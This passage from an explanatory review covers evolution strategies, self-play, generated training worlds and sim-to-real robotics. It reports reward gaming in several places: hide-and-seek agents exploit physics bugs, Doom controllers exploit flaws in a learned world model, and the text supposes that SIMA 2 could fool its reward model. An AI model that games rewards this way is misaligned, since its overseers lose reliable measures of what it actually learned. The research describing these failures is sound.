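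3. Never write E out. For an input u, the variant's output u(M + σE)ᵀ equals uMᵀ + σ(u·B)Aᵀ. The first term uses the shared weights, so the chip computes it for all the variants in one large multiplication. The second takes one dot product and one scaling.
4. Score the variants and send only the scores between machines. Each machine can recreate everyone's random vectors from known seeds.
5. Add up the matrices E, weighted by their scores, and change M accordingly.

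A single E is a rank-one matrix, which is a very restricted kind of change, but a sum of thousands of them can be any matrix, so the update isn't restricted. Using several pairs of vectors per variant brings the method closer to ordinary ES, with an error that falls in proportion to the number of pairs. One pair is enough in nearly all the experiments.

EGGROLL is a hundred times as fast as ordinary ES for billion-weight models with large populations, and it reaches up to 91 per cent of the throughput the chip achieves when it only runs an unaltered model. It adds about 0.03 per cent to the arithmetic for an 8,192-wide layer. The speedup is much smaller on small networks, where EGGROLL ran up to 2.4 times as fast as ordinary ES in three simulated tasks that required several agents to cooperate.

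The hundredfold figure is EGGROLL's improvement over ordinary ES, not over backpropagation. EGGROLL reduces the compute needed to score each variant but not the number of variants needed.

Rank-one changes also don't seem to make the search worse. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL and ordinary ES to train small networks from scratch in 16 simulated environments, including games and robot control, and tuned each method separately for each environment. EGGROLL did better in seven, about the same in seven and worse in two.

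### A language model trained without gradients

One experiment trained a language model from random weights by selection alone. The model is a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. All its weights are eight-bit integers, and it gets the nonlinearity that neural networks need from clipping numbers that grow too large. Backpropagation can't be applied to it directly because it requires gradients, which aren't defined for integers.

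The researchers tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, always with 16 sequences of text per update. Larger populations learned much better, and a population of 2 did badly. The best result was 3.40 bits per byte. This is the average number of bits needed to encode the next character given the model's predictions, so lower is better. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reached 3.58 when trained with backpropagation.

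This looks like a victory for selection over gradients, but the two runs differed in a lot of ways:

| | Selection | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and width | 6 layers, 256 wide | 6 layers, 256 wide |
| Text per update | 16 sequences | 16 sequences |
| Network | recurrent | transformer |
| Numbers | 8-bit integers | 32-bit decimals |
| Training rule | EGGROLL | plain gradient descent |
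| GPU-hours | about 180 | 1 |

Plain gradient descent is a weak baseline. Developers normally train transformers with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and works much better on them. With 180 times the computing, the backpropagation run could also have used a bigger network. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge how much computing their method uses, and present the result as a way to turn extra computing into better learning when text is scarce. To support that claim, they needed to compare their method with the best a gradient-trained model can do on the same text with the same computing, and they did not.

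The difference in arithmetic was probably far larger than the 180-fold difference in GPU-hours. Each sequence went through about 65,000 variants, while backpropagation needs the equivalent of three passes per sequence, so the ratio is around 20,000. The GPU-hours differ by less because backpropagation on sixteen sequences leaves most of a modern chip idle, while running a million variants fills it.

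Both models are also poor. Random guessing takes 8 bits per byte, and today's large language models need less than 1. The network had only about 4.9 million weights, so the largest population had one variant for every five weights. The plain formula gives a relative error of about 2 for that population and about 1,600 for a population of 2.

If that ratio stays fixed as the network grows, the number of variants and the computation needed to run each one both rise in proportion to the weights, so a thousandfold larger network needs a million times as much computation per update. In this experiment, which used 100 characters per variant, one update takes about 10^15 FLOP, or a second on one modern chip. With the same number of characters, an update would take about 4×10^19 FLOP for a billion weights and about 4×10^25 for a trillion, roughly twice the computation used to train GPT-4. Larger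 networks may not need the same ratio, but the experiment doesn't show how far it can fall when training starts from random weights.

Adding variants is also of limited use without adding text. In further runs, Sarkar and colleagues found that a population needs about one sequence per 4,096 variants to do nearly as well as it can. With only four sequences per update, a million variants did no better than a quarter of a million. Extra variants give a more precise estimate of the slope on the text used, but they add no information about other text. By the same ratio, the million-variant run in the main experiment needed about 256 sequences but had 16, so its score of 3.40 is probably not the best that a population of that size could reach.

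### Fine-tuning models that already work

Most of the interest in ES since 2025 has been in fine-tuning, the further training of a language model that has already learned from text. Developers often fine-tune by reinforcement learning, and ES is an alternative to a common version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO scores several of the model's answers to the same question, then uses backpropagation to make the words of the better-than-average answers more likely and those of the others less likely.

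In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to fine-tune all the weights of billion-weight language models with ES. Most researchers had believed the method could not work at that size. Each update used only about a hundred variants of the model, and each variant wrote hundreds of answers. ES did better than GRPO on "countdown" puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a target.

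Sarkar and colleagues repeated the comparison with EGGROLL on RWKV-7, a recurrent language model. After eight hours on one GPU, a 1.5-billion-weight model solved 35 per cent of countdown puzzles with EGGROLL and 23 per cent with GRPO. EGGROLL also did better on school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-weight model. This comparison is fair in the sense that matters to a user, because both methods had the same hardware and time, and the researchers tuned the main settings of both for the countdown test.

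EGGROLL's win over GRPO is probably due largely to its lower memory use. Backpropagation has to store the network's intermediate results, and Adam keeps two extra numbers for every weight. EGGROLL needs neither, so it could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. The advantage is larger with a recurrent model, which needs little memory per answer, whereas a transformer needs more as the answer gets longer.

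On a transformer, the two methods tied. Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, using 2,048 variants, and compared it with published results from an equivalent reinforcement-learning run:

| Test (per cent correct) | Before | EGGROLL | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50.2 | 75.8 | 67.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.4 | 37.3 | 33.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
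| AMC | 33.7 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| MinervaMath | 21.7 | 31.3 | 40.1 |
| Average | 28.0 | 41.4 | 41.4 |

The difference on AIME 2024 is one question out of thirty. The gaps on MATH500 and MinervaMath are larger and go in opposite directions.

EGGROLL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 7 to 33 per cent in twelve hours on 32 GPUs. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 13 to 30 per cent, but that test was not truly held out, because the researchers also used it to choose which checkpoint to report. They had no GRPO run for comparison because GRPO would not fit in memory.

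It is surprising that this works at all, because by the plain formula, 256 variants of a model with 1.5 billion weights should give an estimate whose noise is about 2,400 times as long as the gradient. The small language model trained from scratch could not learn well under similar conditions. Far fewer directions must therefore matter in fine-tuning, which makes sense if the model already has most of the skills and only needs a small change to use them. But the model gained those skills through backpropagation on human text, so the results are little evidence of whether selection could have produced them.

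*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) notes that Qiu and colleagues worked mostly with one dataset and did not look closely at how the model deteriorated during training. It used more datasets and found that ES made models lose abilities they had before. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the forgetting to overfitting on the training questions rather than to ES itself. With suitable settings, the models largely kept their other abilities, even though ES had moved their weights far from their starting values. If that is right, the forgetting is avoidable, but researchers have to test for it separately because the score that guides the search doesn't measure it.

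*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) finds that ES and GRPO reach similar accuracy by changing the weights in different ways. This difference may affect how varied the answers are, which researchers measure with "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. GRPO tends to make a model commit to one way of answering, which helps its first attempt but makes further attempts less useful. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, ES also improved the first attempt, though less than GRPO did, and had a higher pass@k. Using one method after the other gave some of both benefits. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) also uses ES to widen the range of problems a model can solve in repeated attempts, and compares the result with leading models trained by reinforcement learning.

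Evolution strategies are a viable alternative for fine-tuning, at least for models of up to 14 billion weights. None of these studies used them to replace the earlier gradient training.

### When selection is worth its computing

Selection makes most sense when there is no usable gradient, as with the integer language model or a system that passes its work through ordinary software such as a calculator or a database. The gradient can also be missing when a score depends on several outputs at once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model so that its answer to a question agrees with its separate statement about whether it knows the answer. Ordinary training handles the two prompts one at a time and has no gradient for the agreement between them, so the researchers used ES. Reinforcement learning can in principle reward agreement too, so ES was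 more a convenience than a necessity here.

Long delays before a reward also favour selection. Reinforcement learning explores by varying the agent's actions, so if the only reward comes after a million actions, it has to divide the credit among a million random choices. The noise in its gradient grows with the number of actions, unless the agent has learned to predict rewards along the way. ES varies the weights once and then runs the agent for its whole life, so its noise depends on the number of weights, not on how long the life is. Very roughly, ES has the advantage when an agent has fewer weights than it takes actions between rewards. The Harvard agents, with 22,500 weights, could easily meet that condition. An agent with a billion weights would need an extraordinarily long life, or a problem in which few of its weights matter.

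Evolutionary search also benefits from cheap parallel hardware. The scores from a million variants fit into about 105 kilobytes, whatever the size of the network, while the gradient of a billion-weight model takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A search can therefore use many machines with slow connections between them, and chips that can run networks but not train them.

Selection wastes computation wherever a good gradient is available, most clearly in text prediction. Backpropagation can turn the prediction error on every character into a correction for every weight, while scoring variants on the same text discards nearly all of that information.

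Simulated worlds fall in between. Their rewards often come late and their physics often can't be differentiated, which favours ES, but each variant also needs a world to be simulated for it. Suppose an agent has a billion weights, its world takes a billion operations per step, and a million variants each run for a million steps. One update then takes 3×10^21 FLOP, or about five minutes on 10,000 chips. Steps and updates must run in sequence, which adds delay, but a large laboratory could still run a thousand updates. How much the agent would learn from them depends on how many directions in weight space matter when training starts from scratch, which the fine-tuning results don't show.

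Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a model to sell 30 shares of Google stock at the best price in a simulated market, with 65,536 parallel runs. The model's average profit rose from about 4,700 to 12,000. But training and evaluation used the same fixed window of trading in January 2023, and the other traders' recorded orders could not react to the model's trades. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model would do in a real market, where other traders would react and orders would differ from month to month.

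## Games and generated worlds

The recorded traders in Sarkar and colleagues' simulated market could not react to the model, so its task never got harder. In a game between learners, each side's improvement gives the other a harder problem, and nobody has to design the next task. DeepMind used this on a large scale in 2017 with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from millions of games against itself. Within a few years, researchers had built software that adjusts the tasks to each agent's ability. Google DeepMind now also puts agents into worlds that a neural network generates frame by frame as the agents move.

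### A league of opponents

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units. An agent that learns it by playing against itself tends to cycle through strategies, as in rock, paper, scissors. It learns a strategy, then a counter to it, then a counter to that, which may lose to the original strategy. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) avoided this by continuing to play against its old versions.

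Twelve agents learned at the same time by reinforcement learning. Three "main agents", one for each of the game's playable species, had to beat every opponent. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. Learners periodically added frozen copies of themselves to the league as opponents, and by the end it contained almost 900 players.

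A main agent played 35 per cent of its games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players from the whole league. The other 15 per cent were mostly against old exploiters and opponents it had started losing to again. The league favoured harder past players by giving each a weight of (1 − p)², where p is the agent's chance of beating that player. An opponent that the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten has a weight of 0.01, so the first comes up 25 times as often.

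After 44 days of training, with 32 of Google's AI chips for each learner, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of the human players on the game's official ladder. Gradients improved the agents, and the population of 900 AI players served as their environment, a different role from the one a population has in an evolutionary search.

AlphaStar also began by learning to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, and its main exploiters returned to that imitation network each time they were reset. A version that DeepMind trained without human data was far weaker. An agent that starts by playing randomly almost never beats a competent opponent at StarCraft, so it has very little to learn from.

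### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (2019) used no human games. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated room with walls, boxes and ramps, which they could push and lock in place. At each step, the hiders gained a point if none of them was visible and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40 per cent of each game. Nothing in the score mentioned boxes or ramps, yet the agents went through six phases of strategy:

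| Phase | Total games played, roughly | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | Seekers chased and hiders fled |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders locked boxes together into a shelter |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers climbed over the walls with ramps |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders moved the ramps away and locked them |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers rode boxes to the shelter |
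| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders locked every box before hiding |

The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge. But the simulator let an agent propel itself even when it was not on the ground, so a seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box, grab the box and ride it across the room.

In other versions, the agents found more flaws in the physics. Hiders pushed ramps through the outer walls and out of the game. Where nothing penalised leaving the play area, they took a box and ran endlessly. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Competition encourages tricks like these as much as sensible building, because both win games. Surfing even prompted further adaptation, although boxes don't move that way in a real room.

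Each game lasted 240 steps, so 458 million games come to about 1.1×10^11 steps, with several agents acting in each step. The largest Harvard ecologies involved a similar number of decisions, but their agents learned only to forage. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Harvard agents had simpler networks and fewer possible actions. Still, it suggests that with this much experience, the rules of the world and the learning method matter more than a little extra computation.

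OpenAI also tested whether the skills helped with other tasks. It gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks in the same simulator, such as counting objects, locking boxes in a particular order and building to a plan, and let them continue learning. They did somewhat better than agents without that experience on three of the tasks, but slightly worse on counting. What the agents had learned about handling boxes over hundreds of millions of games did not carry over much, even to other tasks with boxes.

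### Software that sets the difficulty

A contest can run out of new problems once one side finds a strategy the other can't counter, as the hiders eventually did. POET (2019) creates its problems separately, as obstacle courses that develop alongside the robots crossing them, and improves the robots with evolution strategies. A new course is added only if an existing robot scores between 50 and 300 on it. A fall near the start gives a negative score, and a nearly perfect crossing gives about 300.

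As a control, Clune and colleagues trained new robots directly on hard courses that POET's robots could cross, using evolution strategies as POET does. The new robots got stuck. Some learned to stop in front of a wide gap because standing still scored better than falling in. Training robots on a series of gradually harder courses also failed for the most difficult ones. POET succeeded because its robots could switch between courses instead of following a fixed sequence. A POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

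DeepMind's XLand (2021) applied the idea to a much larger set of tasks. Each task combined a three-dimensional landscape with a game, and software could generate about 10^16 landscapes and 10^18 games. The goals of the games combined simple relations such as "hold", "see" and "near". For example, a player might meet a goal by either holding a purple sphere while near a yellow cube or seeing an opponent while near a black cube.

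The training had several layers:

1. Each agent learned its current tasks by reinforcement learning.
2. Before using a new task, the software ran ten trial games with the agent and ten with a dummy that acted at random or did nothing. It kept the task only if the dummy did badly and the agent did better than the dummy but not too well.
3. From time to time the software compared agents on a broad measure of ability, and the better ones replaced the worse ones, along with their settings for choosing tasks.
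4. After a long period of training, new agents started by imitating the best of the old ones and then went on learning.

The first layer is the learning within a lifetime that Clune's proposal calls for, and the third is an evolutionary search. By the last generation, each agent had taken about 200 billion steps in 3.4 million different tasks. DeepMind tested the agents on landscapes and games that it had kept out of training, including hand-written versions of hide-and-seek and capture-the-flag. The agents earned some reward on nearly all the generated test tasks that were possible. When they didn't know what to do, they often used the crude but fairly general method of moving objects around until the reward came and then stopping.

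DeepMind's AdA (2023) had to discover the rules as well. In its version of XLand, touching one object with another might turn both into something else, and the agent often couldn't see which combinations worked. It got several attempts at each task. The world reset between attempts and the agent's weights stayed fixed, but its memory carried over. In the first attempt it might find that a black sphere and a purple pyramid make the yellow cube it needs, and in the second it would go straight to them. On held-out tasks, AdA improved from one attempt to the next within a few minutes, about as quickly as human players did.

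AdA started from random weights and learned to play without demonstrations, so simulation alone can produce an agent that experiments and remembers the results. Of these systems, AdA provides the strongest evidence for Clune's proposal. But that evidence comes entirely from a world of coloured spheres, cubes, pyramids and slabs, and AdA's progress there eventually levelled off.

### Worlds drawn by a neural network

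To get richer tasks, DeepMind trained a *world model* instead of adding more objects and rules by hand. A world model is a neural network that predicts what an environment does next, so it can stand in for a simulator. Google's *Ask a Techspert* explains that there is "no game engine running in the background". If you walk into a ball, the network draws the ball rolling away because it predicts that the ball will roll. Google DeepMind (2024) presented an earlier version, Genie 2, as a source of unlimited training environments for future agents. This is one possible answer to Ngo's question about what researchers would train on if computing power were plentiful.

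Genie 3 produces a scene from a written description, at 24 frames a second and 720p. It generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, so small errors build up. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, report that the scenes stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model can recall what a place looked like up to about a minute earlier. Users can add a storm or a new character by typing, but the agent can do little beyond moving around, and the model has trouble with several independent agents in one scene. It therefore cannot yet support arms races like the one in hide-and-seek.

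The public first got to use Genie 3 in January 2026, through an experimental research prototype (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Developers have had access to Genie 4 since November (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026).

Genie 4's scenes look more realistic, but they don't last any longer. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that objects can change or drift, especially in longer sessions. It lists training agents such as SIMA among future applications, so the published evidence about learning in these worlds still comes from Genie 3.

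### How SIMA 2 trains itself

SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025) is an agent that plays three-dimensional games as a person would, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team built it from a small version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, which can also interpret images. Most of its gameplay data came from people, who played the games and described what they were doing or followed one another's instructions. The team then trained it further with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks suggested by people. In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced players.

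After that it can continue without new human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model, the "task setter", looks at the scene and gives an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the "reward model", watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, taking off marks for unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts. The task setter can then concentrate on the skills that scored badly.

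Unlike an evolutionary search, which selects among agents, this loop selects among one agent's attempts. It could run in almost any world because the reward model needs only the video and an instruction in words.

The SIMA Team first tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not been trained on. The agent at first completed less than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. After several rounds, its average score exceeded 50 on every task, and its overall average passed that of people with hours of experience. In another experiment, the task setter chose the tasks. With a person giving it instructions, the resulting agent progressed far enough to build a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 could not do.

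The second experiment took place in worlds generated by Genie 3. The team trained the agent on tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it on tasks in the countryside, such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the countryside tasks, so the improvement can't come only from remembering particular streets.

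One weakness of both experiments is that the same reward model was used to train the agent and to score the results. The team had adjusted the reward model's instructions to match human preferences on a small set of videos, but training reinforces whatever the model scores highly, including behaviour it overrates by mistake. Ratings from people who had no part in the training would be better evidence. The shelter result in ASKA is less open to this doubt because the game determines whether a shelter exists.

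The countryside was also similar to the city, because nearly all the tasks in both involved finding something and walking to it. An agent that got better at searching and steering in streets would also do better in a wood. A harder test would be to train the agent to find things and see whether it got better at building them.

### Why the most varied worlds are the slowest

The Harvard ecology handles about 2.4 million agent steps a second on one H100 chip. Other simulators for graphics chips and similar hardware are about as fast. XLand-MiniGrid, a flat, simplified imitation of XLand, runs at millions of steps a second, and so does Google's Brax physics engine with simple robot bodies. Richer worlds are slower, and generated ones are slower still:

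| Environment | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard ecology | one chip | 2.4 million |
| Hide-and-seek | a computing cluster | 260,000 |
| XLand (2021) | eight AI chips per agent | 50,000 |
| Genie 3 | reportedly one chip per session | 24 |

The hide-and-seek figure comes from a run that reached ramp defence after 31.7 billion steps in 34 hours. The hardware listed in the last row is less certain because the source is a news aggregator, Particle.news' *Google Launches Project Genie, an Experimental Tool for AI-Built Interactive Worlds*. If the listing is right, one chip runs a hundred thousand times as many steps in the Harvard world as in Genie 3.

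A grid world is fast because a few simple rules update a few numbers for each square. Genie is slower because it has to run a large network for every frame. The network has to be large to produce varied worlds, since it stores what it has learned about sweet shops, mushrooms and everything else it might have to draw.

Genie 4 has a public price, which helps in judging what a search would cost. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report based partly on Google's documentation, gives it as about $0.10 a second, or $6.05 a minute. That is about $4,200 for a million frames. At this price:

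- Scoring a million variants for one minute each, as a single update of evolution strategies would require, costs about $6 million.
- The 200 billion steps that each XLand agent took would cost about $840 million, at one frame per step.
- A life of a million steps, at ten steps a second, would cost about $10,000. A generation of a billion such lives would cost ten trillion dollars.

If an H100 rents for three dollars an hour, a step in Genie 4 at Google's price costs about twelve million times as much as a step in the Harvard ecology, though Google could presumably run the model for less than it charges. If effective computing grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, and all of that growth applied to world models, the price of a step would take about seven years to fall to the Harvard simulator's present level.

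Sessions in these worlds are also short. 凤凰网科技 reports that a session lasts at most 120 seconds and can't be resumed, and that the picture is most reliable in the first 45 to 90 seconds. Even customers on the highest tier get only ten sessions at once and a thousand requests a day, or about 33 hours of experience. Google's own researchers aren't bound by those quotas, but they use the same model. An agent can therefore learn short tasks in these worlds, such as finding a mushroom, but not tasks that take much longer than a session, such as looking after a farm.

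In principle, a world model doesn't have to run in real time. A network that predicts a compact summary of the scene, without drawing it, can run much faster. The Dreamer agents of Danijar Hafner and colleagues practise inside predictions of this kind, and in Minecraft they learned to collect diamonds without human demonstrations. But each of those world models learns one environment from the agent's own experience there, so the faster simulation again offers less variety.

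A language model can also write ordinary simulators. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a coding agent that builds three-dimensional worlds from written requests and makes them harder or easier depending on how well the learner is doing. The system is similar to POET but more capable, with a language model replacing the random changes to hills and gaps. The researchers found that adjusting the difficulty kept training from stalling and improved results in unfamiliar worlds. A world made of code needs the language model only while it is being built, so it should take far less computing than one that a network draws at every step. However, it can contain only what the engine can represent.

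### Learning the simulator's mistakes

The hide-and-seek agents exploited flaws in a physics engine that people had written and could repair. But a world model may have flaws anywhere, and they can't be fixed by correcting a line of code. The clearest demonstration of this problem is the 2018 work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that popularised the term "world model".

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. They then used evolutionary search to train a controller of about a thousand weights entirely inside the imitation, and tested the controller in the real game. The score is the number of steps survived, up to 2,100. The setting in the first column controls how random the imitation's predictions were.

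| Randomness | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest randomness setting, the controller survived almost to the end of every imitated game but did slightly worse in the real game than random movement, which scored 210. Controllers could move in ways that kept the imitated monsters from throwing anything. More randomness made these tricks unreliable, so the search had to find controllers that dodged what the monsters threw. Too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from. The controller that did best in the real game had less than half the top score in the imitation, and choosing by imitation score alone would have selected one of the worst controllers for the real game.

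An agent could exploit Genie's drifting objects in a similar way. If it has to find a red mushroom, it might learn to spin round, or to keep the camera on a blurry patch of undergrowth, until Genie generates one. The reward model would give a high score because the mushroom appears in the video, and it has no record of what was in the scene before. The SIMA Team does not report this failure, but it is possible, and a longer search would have more chances to find it.

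Using the same family of models throughout may increase the risk. SIMA 2, its task setter and its reward model all come from Gemini, and Genie 4 now relies on Gemini models too. If Gemini is wrong about how some object behaves, the generated world could contain the error, the agent could learn it, and the reward model could score it as correct. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats improving the agent, the world model and the evaluation model as a single loop. That should help if the corrections come from real observations, but corrections from one Gemini model to another would be a weak check.

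### New tasks and new kinds of task

Researchers describe most of these agents as general, or as steps towards general agents. Success on a task that the agent has never seen counts for less if the task uses the same pieces as the training. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a survey of about 2,000 publications, note that agents with superhuman scores on one benchmark can fail badly after small changes to the environment. It helps to separate two claims:

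| System | Unseen tasks of the same kind | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | Beat human opponents it had never met | None; it plays only StarCraft II |
| Hide-and-seek | Played in randomly varied rooms | Small gains on three of five, after more training |
| POET | Crossed new courses | None; it only walks |
| XLand agents | Scored on nearly all feasible held-out tasks | Hand-written games, with the same objects and relations |
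| AdA | Discovered hidden rules in a few attempts | None outside its own world |
| SIMA 2 | Nearly matched people in its training games | Did some tasks in unfamiliar commercial games |

SIMA 2 has the strongest evidence in the last column. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, a game it had never trained on, compared with two for SIMA 1. The tests were hard for beginners: people new to the games succeeded on about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent in ASKA. SIMA 2 also completed the first 15 to 20 minutes of *The Gunk*, a story-based game with a suction tool unlike anything in its training, with a person giving it instructions. However, all of these are screen-and-keyboard games of exploring, collecting and fighting.

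Much of this ability came from people. Minecraft is one of the most discussed games on the internet, so a language model has learned about things like cobblestone before it plays. SIMA 2 learned to use the controls from human play. Without that training, the small Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2 per cent of the tasks in the training games and a larger one on 7.0 per cent, so text and images alone were not enough. SIMA 1 had also learned from human play, but it was not built on a language model, and it could do almost nothing in unfamiliar games. The two agents differ in other ways, but the language model is the most likely reason that SIMA 2 does better in new games.

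The training also left SIMA 2 with scores 15 per cent lower than the original Gemini model's on a mathematics competition and about 20 per cent lower on a set of difficult science questions. The SIMA Team describes these losses as modest, but they are some evidence against the hope that practice in simulated worlds would make a language model more intelligent in general.

Luo and colleagues find a similar split across the whole field, between agents that start with the knowledge in a language model and agents that learn to generalise within one domain. AdA, which belongs to the second group, shows what simulation can do without human examples, but only in XLand. SIMA 2 can act in many more worlds, but simulation supplied only the last part of its ability.

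*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tests whether agents can improve at Game Boy games without being given any tasks, demonstrations or outside information about the games, though they may start from a language model. The researchers adapted several current self-improvement methods and measured the results on 500 tasks. None of the methods consistently raised performance across all the games.

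## Robots trained in simulation

Researchers usually test agents trained in games and generated worlds in other software, so it is hard to tell whether the skills would work outside software. Roboticists can test physically: they train an agent in a simulator, load it onto a robot, and count how often the robot picks up an object or stays on its feet. They call the loss of performance from simulator to robot the *sim-to-real gap*. Most of their agents learn by reinforcement learning or imitation rather than evolutionary search, but the gap is a problem for every method, because an agent can only adapt to what its simulator contains.

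### What simulators get wrong

*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained in simulation for three robots all did worse on the real machines. A robot arm found the cube it had to lift and moved towards it, but often failed to grasp it. A remote-controlled race car parked correctly in the simulator, but the real car often overshot its spot.

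As and colleagues blame the arm's failures mainly on contact and on differences between simulated and real camera images. Contact is hard to simulate because forces change abruptly. A finger just above a cube exerts no force on it, but a millimetre lower it presses hard. Whether the cube then slips depends on friction, which varies with material, dust and wear. The car's problem was also friction, since it is hard to model how tyres grip and slide at speed.

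Delay causes a different kind of failure, because a real motor responds slightly after the command, when the robot has already moved. An agent trained without this delay keeps correcting for a position the robot has left, and it can overcorrect until the robot shakes.

Sensors also behave differently outside the simulator. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, had a four-legged robot search a university floor for objects such as a fridge or a backpack. The robot succeeded in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent reported for the same navigation method in simulation. The operator twice had to stop it from walking into glass that its sensors had missed. Its depth camera had a range of 3 metres, compared with 5 in simulation, and motion blur hid objects as large as wheelie bins. The 8.4-point difference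 is only a rough measure of the gap between simulation and reality, because the building, the objects and some of the software also differed. With 66 trials, chance alone could move the result by about 12 points either way.

### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far an agent's total reward in a simulator can be from its total in reality. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for a task of H steps. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, that the simulator gets the rewards right, and that in every state it puts at most a share δ of the probability on the wrong next state. Then, in slightly simpler notation than theirs:

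|real total − simulated total| ≤ δ × H(H − 1)/2

The bound grows with the square of the horizon, H, because an early error can ruin the rewards at every later step. An error at the first step can affect the remaining H − 1 steps, an error at the second can affect H − 2, and so on. These step counts add up to H(H − 1)/2, and each error has probability δ. Errors in the reward matter less because their total grows only in proportion to H.

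Suppose a two-legged robot receives 50 commands a second and earns one point for each step it stays upright. Its simulator is perfect except that it leaves out the one-in-a-thousand chance, at each step on a real floor, that the robot slips and falls for good.

| Length of task | Simulated total | Average real total | Difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (2 seconds) | 100 | 95 | 4.8 | 5 |
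| 1,000 steps (20 seconds) | 1,000 | 632 | 368 | 500 |
| 10,000 steps (200 seconds) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50,000 |

Going from 2 seconds to 20 makes the loss 77 times as large. The bound in the last row is useless because it exceeds the whole reward. Lobel and Parr correct this by using the fact that the robot can only fall once. Their tighter bound, H − (1 − (1 − δ)^H)/δ, exactly matches the differences in the table because this robot is the worst case.

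To keep the bound at a fixed fraction of the total reward, δ must be inversely proportional to the length of the task. For a life of a million steps, the error per step would have to be about one in ten million to guarantee a loss of no more than 5 per cent. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some researchers let agents practise inside a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time because of the quadratic growth.

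Real robots often do better than the lemma suggests, because a robot that slips can usually catch itself. But the lemma assumes that the error is small in *every* state, and a simulator that is accurate on average can be badly wrong in a few. A search tends to find those states, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controllers did in an imitation of Doom. Lobel and Parr show that the agent that performs best in the simulator can fall short of the agent that performs best in reality by up to twice the bound.

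The lemma's measure of error is also crude for physical machines. If a simulator places a robot's hand a tenth of a millimetre from where it actually goes, the simulator has put all its probability on the wrong state, and the lemma gives no useful bound. Other bounds use the distance between states instead.

### Randomising the simulator

Since nobody knows the exact friction of every floor, roboticists often train agents on many possible values. This is *domain randomisation*:

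1. List the properties that the simulator might have wrong, such as mass, friction and delay, and choose a range for each.
2. Give each simulated copy of the robot its own random values from those ranges.
3. Train one agent across all the copies, usually without telling it the values.
4. Run the agent on the real robot. If the real values lie within the ranges, the real world should look like one more variation.

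The number of randomised copies used in training can affect how well a robot performs in the real world, even when simulated scores don't show a difference. In an experiment by As and colleagues, two agents for a four-legged robot, one trained with 128 copies and the other with 8,192, did about equally well in the simulator. On the real robot, the agent trained with 128 was less stable and scored much lower.

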